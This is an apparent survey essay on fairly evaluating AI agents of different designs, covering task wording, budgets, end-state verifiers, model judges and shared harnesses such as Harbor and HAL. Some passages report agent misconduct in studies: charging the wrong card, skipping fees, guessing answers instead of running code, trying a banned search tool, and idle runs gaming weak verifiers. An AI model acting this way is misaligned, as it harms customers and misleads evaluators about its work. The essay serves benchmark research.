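*τ²-Bench* (2025), the revised version that added the telecom setting, also states the turn rule in the business policies for all three settings. An agent that ignores the rule is therefore formally breaking company policy, so anyone writing a neutral version has to edit the policies as well as the prompt.

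The same question also prevents cutting too much. Before changing a booking, the agent has to list the details and get an explicit yes. This rule dictates the order of steps, but customers would certainly care about it. *PolicyGuard* (2026) divides the airline policy into 43 requirements and finds that 29 of them depend on the conversation or on something the agent looked up earlier. So most of the policy consists of rules about process, and few of them relate to agent design.

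Some necessary information is missing from the agent's prompt altogether. The instructions for the simulated customer explain when the conversation ends, but the agent never sees them. A neutral statement for the airline setting might contain the following:

| Part | Neutral wording |
|---|---|
| Goal | Resolve the customer's request as far as the attached policy allows. |
| Information | The policy, the customer's answers and the booking database. The time is 15:00 EST on May 15, 2024. |
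| Actions | Send the customer a message, which returns a reply. Call any listed booking function. The functions will carry out changes that break the policy. |
| Constraints | Follow the policy. Before any change to a booking, give the customer the details and obtain a clear yes. |
| Answer | The bookings as you leave them, and what you have told the customer. |
| Limits | A sum of money and a time, both in figures. |
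| End | The customer closes the conversation, or you transfer it to a human. |

The date matters because the policy lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking. An agent whose harness supplies today's date instead of the task's would wrongly refuse customers who are still within that window.

Treating a message as an ordinary action also lets agents that run their own loop take the test. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) does this in τ²-bench by giving the agent a tool for asking the customer a question. Its prompt also forbids questions in free text, which is again a rule about the channel rather than customer service.

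### Fixing the meaning and leaving the channel open

The ICLR essay proposes to make this separation general through a meta-protocol, a shared way for benchmarks to represent tasks, actions, observations, documentation and the conditions that end a run. Agents could still use a browser, a terminal, MCP or another channel. "Cancel this reservation" would mean the same thing whether the agent clicks a button, types a command or calls a function. The essay advises against choosing one existing protocol for everyone, because agents are still changing and testers may want to compare protocols.

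This is more a list of requirements than a finished design. Rodionov's EnvTraverse framework is a working system that implements much of it. Each environment supplies a description, accepts actions in JSON, returns observations as files and decides when the session ends. But the framework also fixes the channel for sending actions, so every agent needs a small client that can use it.

Rodionov also holds that any change to the description, actions or observations creates a new version of the environment. Adding a command that runs a program and waits for the result would be such a change. On this view, a booking site with buttons and the same site with functions are two tests, while the meta-protocol is based on the assumption that they can be one. To find out which view is right for a given task, someone would have to run the same agents through both channels and compare the scores.

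The essay's checklist also bars strategy hints, instructions on how to behave, and helpers that make up for an agent's weaknesses. In practice, it is hard to decide what to exclude. In describing ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games, Rodionov tells the agent that restarting a level uses up an action, which is a fact about the game. He then advises it not to restart unless it has lost, which is strategy. A strict author would delete only the advice.

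Having a script perform a step for an agent may affect scores more than advising the agent to do it. When Rodionov had a script do the restarting instead of the model, which already had the advice in writing, average scores rose by 2.4 to 11.1 points, closing 34% to 60% of the gap to an agent designed for these games. Token use also rose, nearly threefold in one configuration, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. Still, if the benchmark had done the restarting for every agent, it would have hidden a real difference between them.

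### Unequal senses, tools and knowledge

A task presented only as images on a screen excludes agents that work with text. That is appropriate if the test is about operating a computer by sight, but it is an unintended side effect if the test is about correcting a spreadsheet. Rodionov supplies each ARC-AGI-3 frame both as an image and as a grid of characters. More agents can then attempt the task, but a coding agent can also use code to analyze a puzzle that people solve by looking. Rodionov did not compare scores between the two formats, so the size of that advantage is unknown.

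Tool descriptions also help an agent, because one that receives only flight-booking functions can tell what kind of problem it faces. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) removes this clue by putting the tools from all its benchmarks into one pool, from which the agent must choose. This favors agents whose harnesses are good at searching long tool lists, which is fair because real deployments can require the same skill. However, the Terminal-Bench leaderboard counts it as cheating if a submitter writes extra notes on the tasks for one agent.

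Search is the hardest of these to equalize. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of scientific research tasks, gives every agent the same literature search, limited to papers from before a cutoff date. Agents with their own tools may enter, but the leaderboard labels each agent's tools as standard, custom interface or fully custom. The best overall agent, Asta v0, scored 53.0% with fully custom tools, while ReAct, a simple loop around GPT-5, scored 44.0% with the standard ones. The labels show that the two agents used different tools, so better reasoning may not account for the whole 9-point gap.

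A tester can instead forbid outside search, but has to check that the ban works. Rodionov switched off web search in Codex and restricted its network access, yet a second search tool remained available through Codex's app service. Agents tried to use it in 15 of 8,424 task runs, and Rodionov discarded all five batches that contained those runs.

### Which budget is fairest

A limit on steps penalizes agents that take small steps. A step may be one mouse click for one agent and a 50-line script for another. *SceneActBench* (2026), a test of acting in 3D scenes, rescored its runs as if they had stopped at various limits between 10 and 150 steps. From the lowest limit to the highest, agents' overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points, and their ranking changed with the limit. Counting steps is reasonable when actions carry a penalty in the environment itself, as in a maze where the aim is to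 use few moves and every agent can think as long as it likes between them.

Tokens capture reading and thinking as well as acting, and they are easy to reproduce. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), which asks for code fixes with machine-checked proofs, average input tokens differed by at most 22% between repetitions of the same setting. Average running time differed by as much as 79%, because the load on the machine varied. But a token is not the same unit for every model, since models split text differently and differ in price. Harnesses that resend the whole history also look extravagant on a raw count, although providers charge much less for text they have recently stored. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) prices new input, stored input and output separately, and notes that runs with similar token totals can differ several-fold in dollars. Rodionov uses a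 fixed weighting for the same purpose:

C = cached input / 60 + new input / 6 + output

Six million tokens of new input thus count as 1 million, and the same amount of cached input as 100,000.

Cost in dollars can be measured for any design, including agents that combine several models or pay for a search service. Bragg and colleagues calculate costs from a frozen price list, so a price cut does not make newer agents look more efficient. Measuring in dollars also shows when a model with cheaper tokens does not save money. In their tests, Gemini Flash and Llama Scout were 3 to 25 times cheaper per token than o3 or Sonnet, but they often took more steps or got stuck in loops, and a ReAct agent using them could end up twice as expensive. The drawback is that prices are business decisions, and an open-weight model's price depends on who hosts it.

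Time matters most to a waiting user and is the hardest to keep equal. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the model service responds more slowly when busy, though nobody measured the effect. Time limits and token limits can also favor different agents. In *GateTruth* (2026), a test of chip-design code, the median Haiku run used 207,686 tokens and took 112 seconds, while the median Sonnet run used 145,978 tokens and took 166 seconds. A tight token limit would therefore favor Sonnet, and a tight time limit would favor Haiku.

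Testers have handled time limits in different ways. In 2025 the agent OB-1 reached the top of the Terminal-Bench leaderboard after its developers set every limit to 30 minutes, although most tasks allowed five. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains why the maintainers withdrew the score. OB-1 then came first again under the correct limits. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench allows eight hours for every task, and frontier models rarely or never run out of time. However, such a long limit does not penalize wasteful agents. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, while Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. *TML-Bench* (2026), a data science test, runs each task with limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds, because producing a quick first answer and improving it are different abilities.

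Memory is also a budget. Anthropic ran one model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that scores differed by 6 points between strict and unlimited computing resources. On a statistics task, some models installed large software libraries and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a set amount of memory and stopping the run only at a higher ceiling. When the ceiling was three times the listed amount, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% and scores did not clearly change.

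A dollar budget at fixed prices is the fairest single budget for comparing finished agents of different designs, because it requires the fewest assumptions about how an agent works. The limit should be high enough that few runs reach it, and scores should be reported at several levels of spending. The task should include a time limit when the job has a deadline.

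## Scoring the result instead of the steps

End-state scoring judges only the state in which an agent leaves the environment, so it doesn't penalize agents for working differently. Suppose a task asks an agent to order parts in a company's business software. One agent writes a short script that creates the purchase order in a single call, while another opens the ordering page, fills in a dozen fields and clicks a button. A verifier that compared their steps with a reference sequence would fail at least one of them just because its steps were different.

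An end-state verifier receives only the starting state s₀ and the final state s_T, not the whole trial τ, so its result is r = v(s₀, s_T). Two agents that leave the environment in the same state therefore get the same score, whether they clicked or wrote code and however many steps they took. The verifier needs the starting state because some requirements specify what must not change. In customer service tasks, the final state must also include the reply to the customer.

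SWE-bench and tau-bench already score mostly by the final result. This is hard to do well because the verifier has to accept every valid final state, including those its author never thought of. Tau-bench avoids the problem by giving each task one correct final database, but much ordinary work has many good outcomes.

### One specification for the task and its verifier

In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) describe a way to accept many correct outcomes. They argue that verifiers often go wrong because people write the instruction, starting environment, reference solution and verifier separately, so the four describe slightly different tasks. They call this artifact drift. Their method generates all four from one constraint program, which lists the decisions to make, the rules those decisions must satisfy, and usually a quantity to minimize or maximize.

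They used the method to build ERP-Bench, a set of 300 tasks in purchasing and manufacturing. Agents work in Odoo, an open-source program that companies use to manage orders, stock, production and invoices. (ERP stands for enterprise resource planning, the usual name for such software.)

In one case that Rana and Ivanov describe, two customers each order 10 units of a product. The warehouse holds 5 units, and two suppliers sell more at the same price p and with the same delivery time. Let a₁ and a₂ be the units that each customer gets from stock, and b₁ and b₂ the units the agent buys for each customer. The program is then:

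minimize p(b₁ + b₂), subject to a₁ + b₁ = 10, a₂ + b₂ = 10 and a₁ + a₂ ≤ 5

Adding the two equations gives b₁ + b₂ = 20 − (a₁ + a₂) ≥ 15, so the lowest possible cost is 15p. The agent may give the stock to either customer, buy from either supplier, and place the orders on any schedule that meets the deadlines. The verifier accepts all these outcomes because it checks the rules and the total cost instead of comparing the result to a single stored answer.

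The real tasks are larger. An easy one has about 20 decision variables and 56 checks on average, and a hard one has 97 variables and 123 checks. For each set of prices, quantities and deadlines, a solver either proves what the best possible result is or discards the set. Templates then turn the solved program into the instruction, the Odoo records, the reference solution and the verifier.

The score runs from 0 to 100. Following the rules earns 25 points, and coming close to the optimum earns up to 60. The other 15 are for traceability, meaning that each purchase or production order lists the sale it serves. An agent that breaks any rule gets only partial credit for the rules it followed, and no points for optimality or traceability.

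### Three kinds of agent under one verifier

Rana and Ivanov ran coding, browser and computer-use agents on the same tasks. The coding agents called Odoo's programming interface, the browser agents used its web pages through a structured list of page elements, and the computer-use agents saw screenshots and clicked at screen coordinates. Twelve combinations of model and interface produced 16,159 trials. Two computer-use combinations stopped early because the models had earned no points, so the overall results come from the 15,000 trials of the other ten.

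Agents followed all the rules in 25.9% of those trials and reached the optimum in 17.4%. When they followed all the rules, they averaged 93.4 out of 100 on optimality. Most failures therefore came from breaking a stated rule rather than from choosing an allowed but suboptimal plan.

The next table gives the share of tasks that agents solved at least once in five attempts, and the cost per task.

| Interface | Easy tasks, all models | Hard tasks, all models | All tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 | Cost, Claude Opus 4.7 | Cost, GPT-5.5 |
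|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 70.5% | 22.3% | 60.7% | $5.37 | $5.28 |
| Browser | 46.5% | 7.7% | 44.3% | $76.88 | $17.65 |
| Computer use | 56.0% | 9.5% | 38.3% | $32.71 | $16.25 |

Computer-use agents seem to beat browser agents in the all-model figures, but those figures appear to depend mainly on the two strongest models, since the other two scored nothing and stopped early. With Claude Opus 4.7 alone, the browser agent solved more tasks than the computer-use agent but cost more than twice as much. The ranking of models also changed with the interface. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 among coding agents, while Claude led among browser and computer-use agents.

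The same verifier scored runs on all three interfaces, so different scoring rules cannot explain these gaps. The limits of 400 turns and one hour per run might explain part of them, because clicking agents take smaller steps and were probably hurt more. Rana and Ivanov also point out that the agents had different tools, so the results compare whole agents and don't isolate the effect of the interface.

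### Testing the verifier first

A generated verifier can still be wrong, so Rana and Ivanov tested theirs with runs whose correct score they knew. An agent that does nothing should score zero and the reference solution should get full marks, and both did on all 300 tasks. A language model also compared the parts of each task and flagged contradictions.

The proven optimum also helps check the verifier and the constraint program, because no run that follows all the rules should beat it. In the example with two customers, a run that cost 14p would have left one customer a unit short. If the verifier still counted that run as following every rule, the verifier or the constraint program would be faulty. None of the 16,159 trials produced such a result.

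None of these checks can detect a rule missing from the constraint program. If the company bars a certain supplier and the program omits that rule, the instruction, the reference solution and the verifier omit it too, and every check passes. Rana and Ivanov acknowledge that their method makes the parts of a task agree with one another but can't guarantee that the shared specification is right. The method also suits only work whose success is visible in a company's records, which excludes negotiation, for example.

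In older benchmarks without such checks, an agent can pass tasks by doing nothing. Rana and Ivanov cite *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, which found that idle agents pass 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains how the same thing happens in the revised version, τ²-bench. On 24 airline tasks, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, for example because the policy forbids what the customer wants. An agent that never replies therefore leaves the same database as one that correctly refuses. On 23 of these tasks, the verifier also requires nothing of the agent's messages, so the idle agent gets full marks.

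Idle runs reveal only the crudest faults. Zhang, Bai and colleagues also tested verifiers with near-misses, which are reference solutions with one step removed or one value slightly changed. Of the 146 airline and banking tasks they examined in τ²-bench, 33 had a verifier that rejected the idle run but accepted at least one near-miss. On those tasks the verifier rejected an average of 53% of the near-misses, so an agent that skipped a required step would have passed about half the time. In DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the reference patch still received full marks on 36 of 106 tasks after one block of changes was removed. On such tasks, an agent whose harness makes it finish and check the whole job scores no higher than one that stops early.

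A verifier can also be too strict. Shi and colleagues audited the hardest tasks in Harbor while choosing the Harbor-Index set and rejected about a third as broken. Leading models mostly failed these tasks, so the share of broken tasks overall is probably lower. One task from SWE-bench Pro required specific labels on web page elements and wording in log messages that the instruction didn't mention. CRustBench asks agents to translate programs from C to Rust, but its tests work only with one hand-written interface, so a correct and memory-safe translation fails if its functions take inputs in a different form.

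Only a correct solution that differs from the reference can expose these two faults, because the verifier gives the right score to both an idle run and the reference solution. Faults of this kind matter especially when the agents differ in design, since they favor whichever agent works most like the benchmark's author. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested for them in τ²-bench, and no task rejected a correct variant. But their variants only added something harmless to the reference solution, such as an extra lookup, which is a milder test than a solution an agent finds in its own way.

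Running the reference solution should catch the third fault that Shi and colleagues describe. It affected all four GAIA2 tasks that reached human review. In GAIA2, events occur while the agent works, and the verifier waited for simulated events that never came, so every run timed out. The fault was in the adapter that connected GAIA2 to the Harbor evaluation harness, so a benchmark needs these checks again whenever someone moves it to a new harness.

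### Harm that the score does not show

The main objection to end-state scoring is that an agent can do harm on the way to its result. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used a language model to search agents' transcripts for such behavior. In tau-bench's airline setting, an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. Another bought a ticket with the wrong credit card and could not reverse the payment. An agent running GPT-5 added a bag to a booking without charging the $50 fee.

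All of these examples come from one harness, which Kapoor and colleagues later excluded from their results because its prompt contained tasks from the test. The examples show that such errors occur but are poor evidence of how common they are.

A wrong charge normally appears in the booking database, so an end-state verifier can detect it and fail the run. But the score does not show how bad the failure was. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web agent gets the same zero for leaking a user's credit card details as for declining to answer, although only the leak harms the user.

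Other harm may not show up in the state that the verifier checks. An agent could email a customer's details to a stranger and then make the booking correctly, and a verifier that checked only the bookings would give it full marks.

The way an agent reaches a correct result can matter too. On CORE-Bench, some agents guessed the answer from general knowledge or looked for it in the text of the original code instead of running the code. In the final report file, a lucky guess looks the same as a reproduced figure. Someone who only needs the figure might accept a correct guess, but the benchmark is meant to test whether agents can reproduce research.

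### How to catch harmful steps

Testers can look for harmful steps in several places, and the choice determines which agents they can test.

| Method | What it examines | What it assumes about the agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden-state checks | The final state | Nothing about how it works | Harm that leaves no trace in that state |
| Rules applied to logs kept outside the agent | Requests that reached each service | It acts only through services that keep logs | Harm that no rule anticipates |
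| A model judge reading the transcript | What the agent wrote and did | Its harness exports a complete, readable record | Actions missing from the record, and violations the judge overlooks |
| A model judge that inspects the environment | Files, databases and the results of its own tests | Little, if it does not rely on the transcript | Harm that the agent has undone, unless a log shows it |

Forbidden-state checks fit most easily into end-state scoring. ERP-Bench fills Odoo with records unrelated to the task and checks that the agent has not changed them. Tau-bench gets a similar effect by comparing whole databases, so any unwanted change that remains at the end makes the run fail.

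Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, added logs to catch what a final state can miss. Many of their 300 tasks use simulated services, such as email, calendars and customer records, and each service keeps its own log of every request it receives. The evaluation harness also records the agent's tool calls and the final state of its workspace. In 86 of the tasks, 125 rules forbid particular actions, such as emailing someone the task never authorized or closing a support ticket while the problem remains. The score is:

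S = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

A single forbidden action sets both the safety score and the whole score to 0. In one task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list has three people named Zhang. Nine of the 14 models scored zero in all three attempts because they emailed one of the Zhangs without asking which one was meant. The rule concerns an email that was sent, so it could apply equally to agents that click and agents that write code.

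This formula does not solve the problem of severity, because a harmful run and an idle run can both score zero. Ye and colleagues record the type of each violation, however, so a tester could report harmful failures separately or penalize them differently.

The robustness term is less neutral between agent designs. Ye and colleagues can make services fail at random, and robustness is the share of failing tool types from which the agent later gets a successful response. An agent that finds the same information through another service loses credit, while an agent whose harness automatically retries every failed call can gain credit even if the model did not request the retry. This does not affect the main results, because Ye and colleagues turned off random failures for those runs, so robustness was always 1.

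Claw-Eval also ran every model in one harness, so its rules could refer to that harness's tool calls. An agent with a different harness might name its tools differently or combine several actions in a script. Rules that use only the services' own logs would still work, as long as the agent had no other way to reach those services.

### What model judges overlook

Ye and colleagues tested whether a model judge could replace the rules. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the full transcript of each run, including every tool call, along with the source code of the scoring program. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations (44%) that the rules had found in runs from five models, and 37 of 96 (39%) in runs from all 14 models.

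The 44% measures how often this judge failed to apply a rule even though it had most of the evidence. The paper presents the figure as a failure of evaluation without access to an agent's steps, but the judge was given those steps, so the figure does not measure how much harm an end-state verifier would miss. When Ye and colleagues also gave the judge the services' complete logs, it missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms in 50 clean runs.

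Two human reviewers, who did not know which method had flagged which run, agreed with the rules on all 12 disputed cases. The comparison still favors the rules because it counts only violations that the rules found. Both totals leave out harm that nobody wrote a rule for, and a judge might have noticed some of it. A stronger judge than Gemini 3 Flash might also have missed fewer violations.

Model judges did much better on questions that have no exact rule, such as the quality of a text. The judges in Claw-Eval gave the same score as human reviewers on 95% of 300 randomly chosen items of this kind. Exact limits are harder for them. The judge of MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, is instructed to accept numbers that are off by up to 5%. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested it, it rejected numbers that were 4% off on 100 of 500 tasks and accepted numbers that were 6% off on 40. It also changed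 its verdict on 72 tasks when it scored the same answer twice.

Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of the problems their judge had flagged, and between 87% and 100% of the flags were correct, depending on the benchmark. They did not measure how many problems the judge missed, because the transcripts were too long and complex for people to search reliably.

Their instructions to the judge were also tied to particular agents. For AssistantBench, a test of web research, they told the judge to look for a "done" action in the format of the browser harness they used, and they referred to a limit of 20 steps. A tester would have to rewrite both instructions for an agent that records its work differently. Reading transcripts is still valuable for checking the test itself, and Kapoor and colleagues found the test tasks in the tau-bench harness's prompt this way.

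A judge that can gather evidence itself depends less on the agent's record. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that open files, query databases or rerun code before they decide. It compares five judges that carry out such checks or divide the work among several models, and reports uneven gains over ordinary model judges. The benchmarks used mostly test which of two answers a judge prefers, so they provide little evidence of how well it investigates an agent's work. The Claw-Eval result suggests that a judge with access to more evidence will also need to run exact checks on it.

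### When the transcript and the final state disagree

Zhang, Bai and colleagues recommend using the final state, wherever possible, to judge whether the agent met a requirement, even if it contradicts what the agent wrote. They recommend using the transcript only for what the final state can't show.

One of their cases is a banking task in which the agent must verify a customer's identity. They took a successful run and removed the call that records the verification in the bank's database. The conversation still contained the agent's questions and the customer's date of birth. One automatically written verifier accepted either the conversation or the database record as evidence, so it passed the edited run. Another required the record and failed the run, as did the benchmark's own verifier.

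The banking task also suggests a way to score a necessary step without prescribing how an agent works. If the environment has a place to record the step, the verifier can check the final state for that record. The task statement must then list the record as a requirement. ERP-Bench does something similar by requiring each purchase order to name the sale it serves.

An agent could also log an identity check it never made, and only the conversation would show that the record is false. In tau-bench, the evaluation harness runs the simulated customer and relays the messages, so it has its own copy of the conversation and does not need the agent's transcript.

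## Connecting agents through a shared evaluation harness

A neutral task and a fair verifier help only the agents that can connect to the test. Benchmarks expect different kinds of agent and report results differently, even when the result is a simple success. According to ICLR Blogposts, SWE-bench marks a solved task as "resolved", AppWorld (a test of working across several apps) sets a "success" field, and tau-bench gives a reward of 1. Someone has to write code to handle these differences.

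### From m × n connections to m + n

Testing n agents on m benchmarks takes m × n connections if each agent connects directly to each benchmark. With a shared format, each agent and each benchmark needs only one connection to the format, so the total is m + n. By May 2026, Harbor supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks. Connecting 22 agents directly to 80 benchmarks would take 1,760 connections, while the shared format takes 102. Adding a 23rd agent through the shared format would take one new connection instead of 80.

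A shared format reduces the number of connections only when there are several agents and several benchmarks, specifically when (m − 1)(n − 1) is greater than 1. A benchmark developer with a single reference agent saves work by connecting the two directly, which may be one reason so many benchmarks come tied to one agent. A shared format mostly benefits people who later want to test other agents.

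The formula also leaves out the work of testing each pair. Before each full evaluation, Shi and colleagues ran 1% of a benchmark's tasks with all 16 of their combinations of model and harness, partly to find harnesses that would not install in that benchmark's environment. Across 54 benchmarks, this meant 864 checks, although nobody had to write a separate connection for each one.

### HAL: a function that receives a task

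HAL, the evaluation harness behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, requires little from an agent's developer beyond a Python function, run(input), that receives a task and returns a dictionary of responses. For a coding task, the input would contain the issue report and the response would contain a patch. Inside the function, the agent can call a model once or run its own loop for an hour.

HAL runs this function in a separate environment from the benchmark's software, because benchmarks often depend on old versions of software libraries that conflict with the ones an agent needs. The agent can run on the developer's computer, in a Docker container (a sealed-off package of software), or on a rented virtual machine. Kapoor and colleagues report that before HAL, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week, and running it could take weeks more. With HAL, setup takes hours, and so does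 an evaluation spread over hundreds of virtual machines.

Agents also have to connect to models. HAL uses LiteLLM, a library that translates between the interfaces of different model providers, and it records every model call and its cost. Limitations in this layer or changes by a provider can alter a score even when the benchmark and the agent's code stay the same. LiteLLM did not support GPT-5's reasoning at first, and several agents broke when OpenAI removed an argument that they used with o3 and o4-mini. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model without changing its name. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, could serve differently compressed versions of a model under one name.

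The drawback of such a simple interface is that each agent has to supply its own way of acting in each environment. Most agents in HAL's published runs specialize in one kind of work, such as SWE-Agent for repairing code and BrowserUse for web pages. But Kapoor and colleagues also used HAL to run one generalist agent on CORE-Bench, a small version of SWE-bench Verified and tau-bench's airline tasks. These runs contradict the claim in ICLR Blogposts that HAL's design does not allow the same agent to run on different benchmarks.

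### Harbor: a task in four parts

Harbor standardizes the task and the environment where the agent works. Each task consists of an instruction, an environment, tests, and a solution that shows the task is possible. Harbor was originally built for Terminal-Bench, and its task format comes from that benchmark.

To run a task, Harbor starts a container with the task's files and software, installs the agent in it, and gives the agent the instruction. The agent works until it stops or runs out of time. Harbor then runs the tests, records a reward, and saves the agent's log and token counts.

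Question-and-answer benchmarks fit this format easily. LAB-Bench has 181 multiple-choice questions about figures from biology research. Harbor's adapter copies each figure into the agent's workspace. The agent writes the letter of its choice to a text file, and the tests compare it with the right answer. The adapter also shuffles the choices, because the original order made some positions more likely to be correct or chosen.

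Interactive tests take more work to adapt. In KUMO, a set of reasoning games, the player takes actions and uses the results to identify a hidden truth. The adapter runs each game as a small service beside the agent, and the agent sends its moves through a command-line program. The service prevents the agent from accessing the answer and rejects further moves once the agent reaches its limit.

Converting a test to this format can change what it measures. SimpleQA uses short questions to test whether a model remembers facts, but Harbor's version allows internet access. GPT-5-nano answered 15.8% of the sampled questions correctly in Terminus-2 and 76.2% in Codex. Terminus-2 has only a command line and no built-in web tools, so most of the difference probably comes from Codex looking up the answers. The higher score is fair for an agent that can search, but it no longer measures what the model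 remembers.

### BrowserGym, Inspect and the METR Task Standard

BrowserGym provides a shared interface for web tests. At each step, the agent receives a view of the page, such as a screenshot or a structured list of its elements, and returns a browser action. An agent that supports this interface can run on WebArena and several other web benchmarks without a new connection for each. Alexandre Lacoste, who co-wrote the project's main paper (2025), is also the first author of CUBE, which proposes an interface that extends beyond the browser.

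Inspect is an open-source framework that the UK AI Security Institute released in 2024. An evaluation in Inspect consists of a dataset, a solver and a scorer, and the solver can be anything from a single prompt to a complete agent. A bridge lets outside agents such as Claude Code and Codex run in Inspect's sandbox while Inspect handles their calls to the model. Inspect is still actively used, and AstaBench runs on it.

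METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, published its Task Standard in 2024. The standard defines a family of tasks as a Python class, with functions that set up a container, provide the instructions and score the result. METR has since moved its evaluations to Inspect, which can run tasks in the older format through a bridge.

### Checking that an adapter preserves the test

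An adapter can accidentally change a benchmark's difficulty, for example through a reworded prompt or a newer software library. Comparing its scores with published ones rarely helps detect this, because few benchmarks have comparable published results. Shi and colleagues found results with an overlapping model or harness for only 16 of their 54 benchmarks.

They therefore check each adapter in two ways. First, the reference solution should pass every task, with any exception explained. Second, they run a parity experiment, testing the same agent with the same model, tools, prompt and settings on both the original benchmark and Harbor's version, usually three times each. The adapter passes if the difference between the two average scores is consistent with their standard errors. An automated reviewer, one to three trained people and the team's lead also examine each adapter.

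Running the reference solutions exposed faults in the original benchmarks. On GSO, a test of making software faster, only 89 of 102 reference solutions passed, because running times vary too much between runs. SWE-bench Pro had 15 invalid reference patches, and its grader rejects a correct patch that doesn't end with a newline. The scoring script of DA-Code, a data science test, needed 11 corrections before the benchmark's own answers got full marks. Repairing such faults in an adapter makes the test better than the original, but its scores are not strictly comparable with older ones.

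The parity results look good at first. Shi and colleagues report scores for both versions of 59 benchmarks, and the two scores differ by 2 points or less on 56 of them. The table shows the three exceptions and four of the close matches, with standard errors where there were repeated runs.

| Benchmark | Tasks compared | Agent and model | Original score (%) | Harbor score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
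| FrontierCS (programming) | 10 of 172 | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 68.9 ± 11.5 | 53.4 ± 9.9 |
| PIXIU (financial language) | 435 of 54,083 | Codex, GPT-5-mini | 90.1 ± 3.3 | 85.2 ± 6.4 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 304 of 304 | Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 40.3 ± 0.4 | 43.0 ± 1.4 |
| SWE-smith (code repair) | 100 of 100 | mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GAIA2 (simulated apps) | 100 of 800 | GAIA2's own agent, GPT-5-mini | 6.0 ± 1.0 | 6.0 ± 0.0 |
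| MMAU (understanding audio) | 1,000 of 1,000 | Terminus-2, GPT-4o | 56.6 ± 0.8 | 56.6 ± 0.8 |
| ResearchCodeBench (code from research papers) | 212 of 212 | Codex, GPT-4.1-mini | 41.0 ± 0.4 | 40.7 ± 0.3 |

The rule for passing is easier to meet when the comparison is noisy. The two FrontierCS scores differ by 15.5 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 15 points, so they count as consistent. With only ten tasks, the experiment could have detected only a very large error. A stricter rule would require enough runs to exclude a difference larger than, say, 3 points.

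A close match can also be weak evidence that an adapter works if the model solves few or no tasks. On SWE-smith, the old, weak model solved nothing in either version, and an adapter that made every task impossible would have produced the same result. GAIA2's match at 6% is nearly as uninformative.

GAIA2's adapter is the faulty one, in which simulated events never occurred. In one run, Claude Code worked for 270 steps over 36 hours and received only empty lists of notifications. Neither the parity experiment nor the reference solutions, which passed all 800 tasks, had revealed the fault. The adapter has two modes. One runs the reference solutions and GAIA2's own agent in GAIA2's software, while the other gives command-line agents the same tools through MCP. Both checks probably missed the fault because they used only the first mode.

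MMAU's adapter replaces each audio clip with a written transcript. This makes questions about a speaker's emotion or identity impossible to answer, yet the scores on both sides of the comparison match exactly. Shi and colleagues class MMAU among the benchmarks that originally tested a model without an agent, which account for 33 of the 59 comparisons. For these, they add an agent to a copy of the original and allow small changes to the prompt and format, as long as they make the same changes on both sides. The identical scores suggest that both sides of the MMAU comparison used transcripts. If so, the experiment could not show what the transcripts had removed.

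Some of the evidence is also indirect. For QuixBugs, a set of small programs with one faulty line each, Claude Code ran on the original and an earlier Terminal-Bench adapter, and Codex ran on that adapter and Harbor's version. No agent ran on both the original and Harbor's version, so small differences in the two comparisons could add up.

An adapter that reproduces a benchmark's original results with one agent may not work properly with another. The ResearchCodeBench adapter matched the original almost exactly with Codex, but in the main evaluation all five GPT and Gemini models scored below 1% in Terminus-2. The same models scored between 42% and 87% in their developers' own harnesses. Because the five models differ widely in ability, such a uniform failure probably comes from the way Terminus-2 connects to these tasks. Excluding ResearchCodeBench would also lower Shi and colleagues' estimate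 of how much the harness matters, shrinking the gap they report between Codex and Terminus-2 from 8.7 points to about 7.7.

### How much a poor connection can cost

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement. The study connected the same agent, the general-purpose harness OpenClaw with the model GLM 5.1, to the same tasks in two ways. The benchmark has 350 code-repair tasks from the SWE-bench family, in eight groups of programming languages.

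The minimal adapter put OpenClaw in the task's container, sent it the task, and required the model to write out its patch as text. The full adapter let the model edit the files directly, and the evaluation harness then generated the patch by comparing the repository with its starting state. Averaged over three runs, OpenClaw solved 19.3% of the tasks with the minimal adapter and 71.2% with the full one. Liu and Han cite figures of 19.1% and 73.4% for the same experiment, probably from an earlier version of the paper.

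Most of the difference came from formatting. A patch has to state exactly which lines it changes and reproduce the lines around them, and a wrong line number or a missing line ending can make it unusable. With the minimal adapter, 69.1% of the patches failed to apply to the repository, compared with less than 1.5% with the full adapter. Among the patches that did apply, about 62% solved the task. If the unusable patches had been correct just as often, the minimal adapter would have scored about 62%, so formatting accounts for roughly 43 of the 52 points. This is an estimate, because the patches that applied may have belonged to easier tasks.

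Programmers edit files and let a tool produce the patch, as the full adapter does. The minimal adapter mostly tested the ability to write a valid patch directly, which OpenClaw's users would never need.

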